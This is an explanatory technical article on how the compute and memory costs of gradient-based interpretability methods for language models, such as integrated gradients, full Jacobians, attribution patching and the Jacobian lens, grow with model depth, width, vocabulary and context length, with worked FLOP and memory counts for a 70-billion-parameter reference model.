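# The compute cost of gradient-based interpretability as language models grow

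## Gradients, Jacobians and how their cost is counted

Gradient-based interpretability methods use derivatives to study how a neural network arrives at its output. The derivatives measure how much the output would change if some number inside the network changed slightly. Researchers apply these methods to large language models to score how much each word of a prompt mattered for an answer, to locate the internal parts that produced the answer, or to translate intermediate states into words. This takes computation beyond what the model itself needs, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). One FLOP is one addition or one multiplication of two numbers.

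### The transformer and its residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this architecture by following one vector per token position through a stack of layers. The vector starts as an entry in a lookup table, and each layer adds to it in two steps. The attention block brings in a weighted mix of information from the current and earlier positions. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately, multiplying the vector by a matrix, applying a nonlinear function, and multiplying by another matrix. The running vector is called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company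 Anthropic, compares it to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to.

After the last layer, an output matrix (the unembedding matrix) converts the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. A single forward pass can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, but the model has to generate the answer one token at a time. To avoid recomputing earlier positions at each step, the software stores a key vector and a value vector per position from each attention head in a key-value cache.

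Cost depends mostly on four numbers: the depth L (the number of layers), the width d (the number of coordinates in the residual-stream vector), the vocabulary size V, and the context length T (the number of tokens the model is processing). The reference model for all worked examples has 80 layers, a width of 8,192, a vocabulary of 128,000 and about 70 billion parameters, which are the learned numbers in its matrices. These dimensions match the 70B model in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The reference model is dense, meaning that every token passes through every layer's full set of matrices.

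### From a gradient to a Jacobian

Tahimi (2026), in *Automatic Differentiation from Scratch*, computes the gradient of a function with two inputs, y = u², where u = 2x₁ + x₂. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, u is 5 and y is 25. A small increase in x₁ raises u by twice as much, and y rises by about 2u = 10 times the change in u, so the derivative of y with respect to x₁ is 2 × 10 = 20. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 10, because u rises by the same amount as x₂. The gradient is the pair of these derivatives, (20, 10).

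If x₁ goes up by 0.01, the gradient predicts that y will rise by 0.2, and the true rise is 0.2004. If x₁ goes up by 1, the gradient predicts a rise of 20, and the true rise is 24. The prediction is less accurate for larger changes, which matters for methods such as attribution patching that use the gradient to estimate the effect of replacing an internal value with a quite different one.

Backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the output back to the inputs. It starts with 1 at y, multiplies by 10 at the squaring step, and then multiplies by 2 on the way to x₁ and by 1 on the way to x₂. One pass gives both derivatives, along with the derivative with respect to u, which is on the path. Likewise, in a language model, a single backward pass from one number, such as the logit of the token "Paris", gives that number's gradient with respect to every residual-stream vector at every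 layer and position. This gradient can be turned into an attribution, a score for how much each input token contributed. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common way to do this, which is to take the dot product of the token's vector with the gradient at that token.

Now add a second output to the example, z = x₁x₂. At the same point its gradient is (1, 2). Stacking the two gradients gives a Jacobian, with one row per output and one column per input:

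| | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| y | 20 | 10 |
| z | 1 | 2 |

A backward pass requires a weight for each output. With weight 1 on y and 0 on z, it returns the row (20, 10). With weight 1 on both, it returns (21, 12), the gradient of y + z. Each result is a vector-Jacobian product, a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. The two rows can't be recovered from (21, 12) alone, so one backward pass yields one row's worth of information, and a full Jacobian with m outputs needs m passes. Differentiation can also run from inputs to outputs. Tahimi shows that each pass then yields one column, so a full Jacobian with n inputs needs n passes.

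Training never runs into this, because training differentiates a single number, the loss. Interpretability often does. Suppose an analyst wants to know how a residual-stream vector in a middle layer affects the final-layer vector at the same position. In the reference model that Jacobian has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, about 67 million entries. It is square, so neither direction offers a saving, and an exact answer takes 8,192 passes. (The Jacobian lens, which reads intermediate vectors as words, relies on matrices of this kind averaged over a thousand prompts.)

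Software can run many of these passes as a batch. In an example from the documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing and automatic differentiation, computing 128 vector-Jacobian products on a toy function takes 70.5 milliseconds one at a time and 3.46 milliseconds as a batch. The batch still computes all 128 products, but it is faster because it replaces a slow loop of small operations with one large matrix multiplication. This twentyfold gain doesn't predict the gain on a large model that already keeps its processors busy. FLOP counts measure the amount of computation, and elapsed time can be much longer or shorter than they suggest.

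### Counting the operations

Matrix multiplications account for nearly all the arithmetic in a transformer. Multiplying an input vector x by a matrix W with n parameters takes two operations per parameter, one to multiply it by an input coordinate and one to add the product to a running sum. The total is 2n FLOPs for one token.

In the backward pass, the software computes up to two things from the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. It multiplies this gradient by the transpose of W to carry it to earlier layers, which again takes 2n FLOPs. To find how the parameters should change, it multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by each coordinate of x and adds each product to a running total for the corresponding parameter, which takes another 2n. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, uses this split to derive the standard total for training, 6n per token.

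Most interpretability methods don't change the weights and need only the gradients with respect to activations, the intermediate values that the model computes for a particular input. They can skip the last 2n, so their backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) and much later work use the rule that a backward pass takes twice the compute of a forward pass. That rule is correct for training, which needs gradients for both the weights and the activations. Skipping the weight gradients also saves compute outside interpretability. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* analyses a fine-tuning method that freezes the original matrices and trains small additions to them. It finds that the method needs slightly more than two thirds of the FLOPs of full fine-tuning (four units instead of six, plus a little for the additions).

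According to JAX's documentation, evaluating a function and one vector-Jacobian product takes about three times as much compute as evaluating the function alone, whereas the count above gives two. The documentation's figure is based on functions like the sine, where the computer must evaluate the sine, evaluate its derivative, and then multiply. A matrix multiplication doesn't require evaluating a derivative separately, because its derivative is the matrix itself, so two is the better estimate for a transformer.

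Attention makes a backward pass that computes only activation gradients take more compute than a forward pass. When attention compares positions, it multiplies activations by activations, with no parameters involved, so the backward pass must compute a gradient for both factors. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (Qi, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives separate formulas for the activation-gradient and weight-gradient halves of the backward pass. For one layer of width h and a context of s tokens, the forward pass takes 24h + 4s operations, the activation-gradient half takes 24h + 8s, and the weight-gradient half takes 24h, all multiplied by the same factor. An activation-only backward pass therefore takes about 14 per cent more compute than a forward pass when the context is as long as the model is wide, which is 8,192 tokens for the reference model. At a few hundred tokens the difference is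 negligible.

A forward pass through the reference model takes about 140 billion FLOPs per token, calculated from the model's dimensions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives a feed-forward width of 28,672, with 64 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. Each layer therefore has about 151 million parameters in its attention matrices and 705 million in its three feed-forward matrices, and the 80 layers total 68.5 billion. The output matrix adds 8,192 × 128,000, or 1.05 billion. The input table is the same size, but looking up a row takes no multiplications, so it is left out of the count. Doubling the remaining 69.5 billion parameters gives 139 billion FLOPs per token. Comparisons between positions add roughly 2 per cent at a context of 2,000 tokens, by the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

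| Computation | FLOPs per parameter per token | Reference model, FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 2 | 140 billion |
| Backward pass, activation gradients only | 2 | 140 billion |
| Backward pass, activation and weight gradients | 4 | 280 billion |
| Forward pass plus activation gradients | 4 | 280 billion |
| Forward pass plus both kinds of gradient | 6 | 420 billion |

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. The same arithmetic applies to these models if one counts only the parameters each token uses, but memory still has to hold all the parameters.

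### Why a backward pass needs the saved activations

In the two-input example, the multiplier at the squaring step was 2u, and the software could compute it as 10 only because it had kept u = 5 from the forward pass. Every nonlinear step in a transformer also needs stored values, and so does attention, where each factor's gradient depends on the other factor. Linear steps need fewer. *Fed-pilot* (2024), a paper on fine-tuning models across devices with unequal memory, shows with a three-layer example that the software can discard the input to a linear layer whose weights are frozen, but has to keep the input to a nonlinear layer even if that layer isn't being trained.

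*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) adds up the values stored for the backward pass component by component and reaches 34 bytes per token, per layer, per unit of width. It also includes a term for the attention weights that grows with the context, but current attention software works in chunks and never stores those weights in full. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, uses a rougher count of 20 values at two bytes each, or 40 bytes. For the reference model, the two estimates come to 22 and 26 megabytes per token. Both assume training, so a method that needs only activation gradients can store somewhat less.

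Ordinary generation keeps far less than either. With 8 sets of keys and values per layer, the reference model's key-value cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token at 16-bit precision. Preparing for a full backward pass multiplies the memory per token by roughly 70. This ratio stays the same as layers are added, because each layer has its own keys, values and activations to save, so both amounts grow in proportion to depth.

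Activation checkpointing is a standard way to save this memory by doing more computation. The software stores only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest when the backward pass reaches that layer. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robotics and other physical tasks, says this adds roughly 33 per cent more FLOPs per training step. That matches the count above, since a second forward pass raises the total from 6 units to 8. For an interpretability method that skips weight gradients, the same extra pass raises the total from 4 units to 6, an increase of 50 per cent. The stored layer inputs for the reference model take up 1.3 megabytes per token.

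### Four kinds of cost

Calling a method "expensive" can mean at least four different things, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

One-off preparation is work that an analyst does once for a given model, before looking at any prompt of interest. Examples include averaging Jacobians for the Jacobian lens and training a probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations. This preparation may take a lot of compute in total but very little per use if the result serves for millions of prompts. The analyst has to repeat it when the developer changes the weights enough to make the old result unreliable.

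Each prompt analysed needs its own computation. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the reference model's forward pass takes 140 trillion FLOPs, and one gradient brings the total to 280 trillion. Some methods need many gradients for a single prompt. Integrated gradients, for instance, averages them along a path from a neutral baseline input to the real one, to catch tokens whose influence has levelled off at the real input. Course notes from the Bau Lab's *Week 7* estimate that this takes roughly 50 to 300 passes. Since every step on the path needs a forward and a backward pass, the method uses 100 to 600 times as much compute as running the model on the prompt.

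When monitoring a model as it generates text, the relevant measure is compute per generated token, which is easy to underestimate. With a key-value cache, generating one more token takes a forward pass over a single position, or 140 billion FLOPs. A gradient from that token back to all the earlier ones has to pass through every layer at every earlier position, so with 1,000 tokens of context it takes about a thousand times as much compute as generating the token. It also needs activations that the cache does not hold. Computing this gradient once at the end of a response takes one backward pass over the text, but computing it at every token takes a new backward pass each time, over a text that keeps getting longer. Methods that look only at the current position avoid this problem. For example, a probe that reads one vector adds almost no compute.

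Too little memory can stop a computation from running or force the operator to serve fewer users on the same machine, whereas too small a FLOP budget makes it slow. At 16-bit precision the reference model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a method that stores a gradient for every weight needs another 140, as Torroba-Hennigen (2025) notes for a model of this size in *Hardware-efficient Neural Architectures for Language Modeling*. The servers on which Meta trained Llama 3 each had eight processors with 80 gigabytes apiece, which would leave 500 gigabytes after loading the reference model's weights. The saved activations for one backward pass without checkpointing would fill that space at around 20,000 tokens, while the key-value cache for the same text would need less than 7 gigabytes.

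The evidence needs to show which of these methods' compute requirements grow faster than the compute needed to run the model. The ratio between the two determines whether a method remains practical, because anyone running a larger model already needs the compute for larger forward passes. One activation-only backward pass takes about as much compute as one forward pass at any model size, so a method that needs a fixed number of them stays at a fixed multiple of the forward pass. An exact layer-to-layer Jacobian needs one backward pass for each coordinate of the residual stream. In the Llama 3 family, that means 4,096 passes for the 8-billion-parameter model, 8,192 for the 70-billion-parameter model, and 16,384 for the 405-billion-parameter model.

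## Operation counts: how cost grows with depth, width, vocabulary and context

How fast a method's compute grows relative to that of running the model depends on how many passes it needs. Some methods always need one backward pass, while others need one for each coordinate of the residual stream, each token in the vocabulary, or each token in the text.

### One gradient

Each layer of the reference model has 2.25d² parameters in its attention matrices and 10.5d² in its feed-forward matrices, so L layers have 12.75Ld². At 2 FLOPs per parameter, a forward pass over T tokens takes about 25.5Ld²T FLOPs, and a backward pass for the activation gradients takes about as many. Both counts double when the depth L doubles and quadruple when the width d doubles.

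Compute grows with the context length T in two ways. Every token goes through all the matrices, which takes compute proportional to T, and attention compares each token with the earlier ones, which adds a term proportional to T². According to the formulas of Qi and colleagues, the attention term equals the matrix multiplications in a forward pass when the context is six times the width, or about 49,000 tokens for the reference model. In the activation-gradient half of the backward pass, the two are equal at three times the width, or about 25,000 tokens. (Software that skips comparisons with later positions, which the model ignores anyway, roughly doubles both thresholds.) At very long contexts the comparisons dominate. They take twice as much compute in the backward pass as in the forward pass, so the two passes together take as much compute as three forward passes instead of two.

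Vocabulary size hardly affects the cost of a backward pass. A pass from the logit of "Paris" starts with the 8,192 numbers in that token's row of the output matrix and does not use the other 127,999 rows. If the analyst differentiates the probability of "Paris" instead, the softmax brings in every other token, but the software only has to combine the rows into one weighted sum before the backward pass begins. That sum takes 2.1 billion FLOPs, or 1.5 per cent of a pass over a single token.

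### Integrated gradients

Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan introduced integrated gradients in 2017. The method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input b to the real input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled. For a number F that the analyst wants to explain, such as a logit, the attribution of input coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

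where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In a language model the coordinates belong to the tokens' input vectors, the baseline is often a vector of zeros, and adding up a token's 8,192 attributions gives the token's score. The formula works equally well on the output of an attention head.

In the earlier example, y = (2x₁ + x₂)², the input is x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and the baseline is zero. Along the line between them, the derivative with respect to x₁ is 20α, which averages 10, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 10α, which averages 5. The attributions are therefore 2 × 10 = 20 and 1 × 5 = 5. They add up to 25, which is how much y rises from the baseline to the input. The exact integral has this property for any smooth function. Input × gradient takes less compute because it uses only the gradient at the real input, but here it gives 40 and 10, which add up to 50, twice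 the actual rise.

Software can't compute the integral exactly for a language model, so it averages the gradients at S steps along the line. Each step changes the input vectors and with them every activation in the model, so activations saved at one step can't be reused at the next, and each step takes its own forward pass and backward pass. With 50 steps and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the calculation takes 14 quadrillion FLOPs on the reference model, the same as 100 forward passes over the prompt.

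Too few steps leave an error. In the example, ten steps at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 give 22 and 5.5, and a hundred steps give 20.2 and 5.05. An analyst can check for this error in a real model by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output. Finding that change takes only one extra forward pass. The formula does not tie S to model size, though a function whose gradient changes erratically along the line needs more steps than a smooth one.

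### Full Jacobians and the vocabulary

A Jacobian describes how the whole final vector depends on the input. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines one such matrix for each of the T input positions. The entry in row j, column i is the derivative of coordinate j of the final vector with respect to coordinate i of that token's input vector. One backward pass from coordinate j gives row j of all T matrices, so d backward passes, one for each coordinate of the final vector, produce all the matrices in full. These passes can share the saved activations of a single forward pass.

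The full Jacobian takes d passes of 25.5Ld²T FLOPs each, or 25.5Ld³T FLOPs in total. Doubling the depth doubles this total. Doubling the width multiplies it by eight, because each pass takes four times as much compute and there are twice as many passes. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, compute grows about 50-fold for the forward pass and about 200-fold for the full Jacobian. If developers scale depth and width in proportion, the number of parameters grows as d³ and the Jacobian's compute as d⁴, so a model with a thousand times as many parameters needs ten thousand times as much compute for its Jacobian.

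Software can compute the derivatives of all V logits with d backward passes instead of V, which for the reference model means 8,192 passes instead of 128,000. This works because the logits are a linear function of the final vector (after its last normalisation), which the model multiplies by the output matrix. The software uses the d passes to get the Jacobian of the final vector, then multiplies it by the output matrix to get the derivatives of every logit. The multiplication takes 2Vd² FLOPs per input position, which adds 1.5 per cent to the compute for the 8,192 passes. Differentiating the logits one by one would give the same derivatives but take almost 16 times as many backward passes. An analyst who needs only 50 logits can differentiate them directly in 50 passes, so the shortcut is worth using only for more than d logits.

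Storing the expanded result also takes 2.1 gigabytes per input position at 16-bit precision, because it has 128,000 × 8,192 entries. It therefore makes sense to store the smaller Jacobian and multiply it by rows of the output matrix as needed.

An analyst can save a little compute by starting from a middle layer, because the backward passes then stop halfway down and use half as much.

### Projecting the Jacobian onto one vector

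Liu and colleagues avoid the d passes by choosing a direction v in the space of the final vector and computing only the product of v with each token's Jacobian, which takes one backward pass for all the input tokens. The length of each product is that token's influence score, which measures how far the final vector could move along v if the token's input vector changed by a small fixed amount in the most effective direction.

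Everything then depends on the choice of v, and Liu and colleagues propose three:

- Semantic Scope uses the output-matrix row of one token, and so measures influence on that token's logit.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of the final vector itself. A longer final vector makes the output distribution more sharply peaked, so the score measures influence on the model's confidence.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to the final vector alters the whole output distribution the most. This is the leading eigenvector of the Fisher information matrix, a d × d matrix calculated from the output matrix and the current probabilities.

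With Fisher Scope, the compute required again depends on vocabulary size. Forming the Fisher matrix directly takes about 2Vd² FLOPs. For the reference model that is 17 trillion, or an eighth of a forward pass over a 1,000-token prompt. An iterative method can avoid forming the matrix by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the output matrix and its transpose to find the leading eigenvector. Each round takes about 4 billion FLOPs.

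The projection discards the other d − 1 directions, so a token with a large effect on the final vector at right angles to v can score close to zero. This doesn't matter to an analyst asking why the model said "Paris", since the logit of "Paris" depends only on movement along its own row. But someone who doesn't know in advance what to look for could miss such effects, and in that case Fisher Scope is a reasonable compromise because it picks the most consequential direction automatically.

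### Golden's linear mappings

In *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), Golden computes full input-to-output Jacobians for language models of up to 70 billion parameters, to rewrite the model's calculation for one prompt as a set of matrices.

An ordinary Jacobian won't do for this. In the example above, multiplying the gradient (20, 10) by the input (2, 1) gives 50, although y is 25. Golden's solution is to treat part of each nonlinear step as a constant. In the example, y is u × u. Holding one of the factors at its current value of 5 leaves y = 5u, whose gradient is (10, 5), and multiplying that by the input gives 25. A transformer has three kinds of step that need this treatment:

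- In normalisation, Golden holds the divisor constant.
- In the feed-forward block, Golden holds the gate constant (the factor that scales each value up or down).
- In attention, Golden holds the attention weights constant and lets only the value vectors vary.

The remaining computation is linear in the input vectors. Golden calls the result a detached Jacobian, which has one matrix per input token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's vector and adding the products reproduces the final vector.

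The reproduction has a relative error of about 10⁻³ at 16-bit precision and 10⁻⁶ at 32-bit. In a later version of the work, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, Golden (2025) gets the error below 10⁻¹³ at 64-bit. The 70-billion-parameter model was Llama 3.3 with its weights compressed to 4 bits each, about 35 gigabytes in total.

Golden gives timings for two smaller models, both on an 8-token prompt. Llama 3.2 3B took about 10 seconds at 32-bit precision on a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. That model's width is 3,072, so the count above comes to about 150 trillion FLOPs, or 15 trillion a second, which is plausible for such a GPU if it runs the passes in batches. Qwen 3 14B took 20 seconds at 64-bit precision on a GPU with 40 gigabytes. This timing is harder to interpret because the model, with a width of 5,120, needs nearly eight times as many operations but took only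 twice as long. Its 14 billion weights would also fill 112 gigabytes at 64 bits each, so the GPU can't have held the whole model at that precision. These two timings are therefore a poor basis for estimating a growth rate.

The operation count is a better guide to running time at 70 billion parameters. Running 8,192 passes over eight tokens takes about 9 quadrillion FLOPs, roughly 60 times as many as for the 3B model. At the speed of the 3B run, that would take ten minutes, and a 1,000-token prompt would take 21 hours.

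Golden also describes a version that needs less compute. It uses Lanczos iteration, which finds the directions in which a matrix has the largest effect by repeatedly multiplying vectors by the matrix, without forming it. For Gemma 3 4B, this gave the top 16 directions on prompts of up to 100 tokens. On a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, it reached just over 400 tokens, but only for the top direction of each token's matrix. This can work because a few directions account for most of the effect. Golden measures this with the stable rank, which is 1 when one direction accounts for everything and d when all directions matter equally. Across 100 short phrases, the average stable rank of the first token's matrix was 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B, though Qwen's later tokens had higher values.

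The error of 10⁻¹³ measures only how well the matrices reproduce an output the model has already computed. Golden notes that the detached Jacobian is extremely different a short distance from the input. It therefore must be recomputed for every prompt, and it doesn't predict what the model would do if the prompt changed. The ordinary gradient is the right quantity for predicting that, even though it doesn't reproduce the output.

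### Attributing every generated token

So far the output has been at a single position. Suppose the model has answered a 1,000-token prompt with 500 tokens, and an analyst wants to know which earlier tokens influenced each of the 500. One forward pass over the finished text recovers all the activations. But each generated token needs its own backward pass, because a single pass from the sum of the 500 logits gives only the sum of their gradients.

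Each pass runs over all the positions before its token. For this answer, the passes cover 625,000 positions and take about 400 times as much compute as running the model over the text. Computing attributions for all T tokens of a text takes T passes with an average length of T/2, so the compute grows as Ld²T². Doubling the length of the text quadruples the compute, even when attention accounts for only a small part of it.

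The more demanding methods also need T times as many passes. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 25,000 forward and backward passes for the 500-token answer, and full Jacobians would take 4.1 million backward passes. An analyst who needs only a single score for the whole answer can instead differentiate the sum in one backward pass, but the result doesn't show which part of the answer depended on which part of the prompt.

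### The counts side by side

Activation patching and attribution patching are used to study a model's internal components rather than its input. Activation patching replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and reruns the model. This takes one forward pass per component, so testing every attention head in the reference model takes 5,120 forward passes. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from one gradient, which takes a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass.

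The table gives the compute for a 1,000-token text in the reference model as a multiple of one forward pass over that text (140 trillion FLOPs). It leaves out the attention comparisons, which add a term proportional to LdT² to each pass, and the output matrix's small, fixed share of the compute.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Growth | Reference model, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
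| Gradient of one number, including Jacobian Scopes | 1 | 1 | Ld²T | 2 |
| Attribution patching, all components | 2 | 1 | Ld²T | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, S steps | S | S | SLd²T | 100 (S = 50) |
| One gradient for each token in the text | 1 | T | Ld²T² | 500 |
| Activation patching, C components | C | 0 | CLd²T | 5,120 (all heads) |
| Full Jacobian of one final vector | 1 | d | Ld³T | 8,200 |
| Derivatives of all logits, through the final vector | 1 | d | Ld³T + Vd²T | 8,300 |
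| Derivatives of all logits, one by one | 1 | V | VLd²T | 128,000 |
| Full Jacobian for each token in the text | 1 | dT | Ld³T² | 4.1 million |

In the growth column, the forward pass accounts for Ld²T. Anything else in a method's entry reflects the extra compute it needs on a larger model or a longer text. Activation patching also depends on model size through C, which usually grows because a model with more layers and more heads per layer has more components to test.

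Measured run times confirm that the number of passes matters. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, carry the target token's output-matrix row backward through a linearised version of the model, using one forward and one backward pass. On Llama 3.1 8B with a set of short factual prompts, their method took 5 seconds and activation patching took 15. On a reading-comprehension dataset with much longer prompts, their method took 129 seconds and activation patching took 5,371, so the gap widened from threefold to more than fortyfold.

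### Memory

The earlier figure of 22 megabytes of saved activations per token comes from the training estimate in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*. That estimate is 34 bytes per layer for each unit of width, of which 11 are for the attention block, 19 for the feed-forward block and 4 for the inputs of the two normalisation steps.

When weight gradients aren't computed, the software has to store fewer activations. In each layer of the reference model, it stores the inputs to the normalisation steps (4 bytes per token for each unit of model width), the queries, keys, values and output of attention (4.5 bytes), and the two intermediate vectors that the feed-forward block multiplies together (14 bytes). The total is 22.5 bytes per unit of width in each layer, or about 15 megabytes per token over 80 layers.

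| What the software keeps | Bytes per layer and unit of width | Reference model, megabytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values for ordinary generation | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Layer inputs only, with the rest recomputed | 2 | 1.3 |
| Activations for activation gradients | 22.5 | 15 |
| Activations for training | 34 | 22 |
| The same plus stored attention weights, at 2,048 tokens | 114 | 75 |

A gradient therefore needs about 45 times as much memory per token as ordinary generation. The last row shows why it matters that current attention software works in chunks. The attention weights take 5 bytes per head for each pair of positions, so their total grows with T², and at 2,048 tokens they would already take more memory than everything else. The NVIDIA team that made the estimate recomputed only that part of the layer, which needs a lot of memory but little compute. For GPT-3, they found that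 this saved 70 per cent of the activation memory and added 2.7 per cent to the FLOPs.

Recomputing everything except the layer inputs saves far more memory but takes more compute. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) says this doubles the time spent on the forward pass. When an NVIDIA team measured one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds, and recomputation raised the backward pass from 11.9 to 19.5 milliseconds. The whole training step took 39 per cent longer, compared with the 33 per cent expected from the operation count. The team attributes the difference to communication between GPUs, which partly overlapped with other work in the original backward pass. Even with recomputation, the memory per token is still four times that of the key-value cache.

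The activations saved for one gradient grow as LdT and the weights grow as Ld², so the activations take less memory relative to the weights as models get wider. In the reference model, the activations take 15 megabytes per token, so they match the 140 gigabytes of weights at around 9,500 tokens. In a model twice as wide, they would match the weights at around 19,000 tokens.

For methods with many passes, memory limits how many can run at once. The steps of integrated gradients are independent, but each needs its own saved activations. Running fifty steps together on a 1,000-token prompt would take about 740 gigabytes, more than the 500 gigabytes that an eight-GPU server has left after loading the weights. The passes of a full Jacobian share one set of saved activations, but each has its own gradient to propagate back through the layers. Running all 8,192 at once on 1,000 tokens takes 134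 gigabytes just to hold the gradients at the boundary between two layers. Running them one at a time avoids this but is slower. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) describes a method for steering a model's behaviour that needs a Jacobian for each layer. Skifstad, Yang and Chou report that computing these directly is memory-intensive, while building them one product at a time adds only about 30 per cent to the memory that the model occupies.

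### From operations to time and fidelity

Converting a count into seconds requires knowing how much of its peak speed the hardware reaches. NVIDIA's A100 GPU, introduced in 2020, has a peak of 312 trillion FLOPs per second at 16-bit precision. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* reports that training reached 42 per cent of this peak for a 22-billion-parameter model and 56 per cent for a trillion-parameter model. At 50 per cent, eight A100s would take about a fifth of a second to compute one gradient on the reference model with a 1,000-token prompt. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 11 seconds, the full Jacobian would take 15 minutes, and differentiating each logit separately would take four hours.

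Small jobs can differ greatly from these figures. On one example, Liu and colleagues measured 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass on a single workstation GPU, and concluded that their method's overhead is negligible. They attribute the short backward pass to the absence of weight gradients, which explains why it isn't twice as long as the forward pass, but not why it is less than half as long. With a small model and a short prompt, much of the time goes into starting operations and moving data, so one such measurement is a poor guide to a model with 70 billion parameters.

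Generation is the most important case where time is not proportional to the number of operations. To produce one token for one user, the reference model reads 140 gigabytes of weights and does only about one operation per byte. An A100 can do roughly 150 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so a pass over 150 tokens takes hardly longer than a pass over one. A backward pass over 1,000 tokens takes a thousand times as many operations as generating a token, but for a single user it might take only seven times as long. A company that serves many users at once uses the otherwise idle capacity to process other users' tokens, so the backward pass then takes up a thousand times as much machine time as generating a token.

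Operation counts also don't show whether extra passes give a better answer, and the evidence on integrated gradients is contradictory. Liu and colleagues tested it on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets. They deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell, with lower scores being better. On Llama 3.2 3B and a dataset of passages with a missing last word, random deletion scored −0.23, integrated gradients −0.67, input × gradient −1.12 and Fisher Scope −1.17. Fisher Scope, which needs only a single backward pass, beat integrated gradients in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset and tied in the other.

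Jantsch and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B and got the opposite ranking for the two older methods. Their score combines the damage from deleting the top tokens with how well the model does when it sees only those tokens. Integrated gradients scored 61.6 on reading comprehension, compared with 29.2 for input × gradient, and also led on factual prompts and film reviews. It led on the deletion test alone too, so the different scoring doesn't explain the disagreement, though the different models or tasks could. But the many-pass method again didn't score highest. Jantsch and colleagues' own method, which makes one backward pass, did so on all three datasets.

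## The Jacobian lens: measured costs of fitting and reading it

A full Jacobian takes more than 8,000 backward passes per prompt on the reference model, too many for routine use on new prompts. With the Jacobian lens, an analyst runs those passes once, on a sample of ordinary text, and averages the resulting Jacobians into one matrix per layer. The analyst can then use the matrices to translate intermediate vectors into words without computing any more gradients. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The matrices are fitted only once per model, but reading with them takes additional compute for every token and layer inspected.

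### From an intermediate vector to words

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies an intermediate vector by the output matrix as if the vector had come from the last layer. This works well near the end of the model, but earlier layers can store the same concept along a different direction, and the output matrix then gives the wrong words.

Suppose the residual stream has only two coordinates, and the output matrix uses the first as the score for "cat" and the second as the score for "dog". A middle layer stores "dog" in the first coordinate, and later layers swap the two. The logit lens decodes the middle-layer vector (3, 1) as "cat". The Jacobian of the later layers is the matrix that swaps the coordinates, so it turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), which the output matrix correctly decodes as "dog".

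In a real model the later layers are nonlinear, so the Jacobian differs from one prompt and position to the next. Attention also carries the effect of a change at position t to later positions. The lens averages over all of this:

J_ℓ = average over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual-stream vector after layer ℓ at position t, and h_final,t′ is the final vector at position t′. The result is one d × d matrix for each layer. Gurnee and colleagues average over prompts to isolate the model's general readiness to output a word. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that readiness with how the model is using the concept in that prompt.

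To read a vector h, the software multiplies it by the layer's matrix, applies the model's final normalisation, and multiplies by the output matrix W_U:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

The Jacobian lens scores every token in the vocabulary, and the analyst looks at the highest-scoring ones. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) asked Qwen3.6-27B to describe the atmosphere at a big match without naming the sport. While the model was writing about a boot hitting a "sphere", the lens at a middle layer gave "football" 54 per cent and "soccer" 23 per cent. At the same place, the logit lens gave punctuation and word fragments with probabilities near zero.

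### One backward pass per coordinate

For each prompt in the sample, the fitting procedure is as follows:

1. Run a forward pass and save the activations.
2. Choose coordinate i of the final vector. Put a gradient of 1 on that coordinate at every position and 0 on all the others, and run one backward pass.
3. At every layer, average the gradients that arrive over the positions. This average is row i of that layer's matrix for this prompt.
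4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for all d coordinates.

Averaging the matrices over the prompts then gives the lens.

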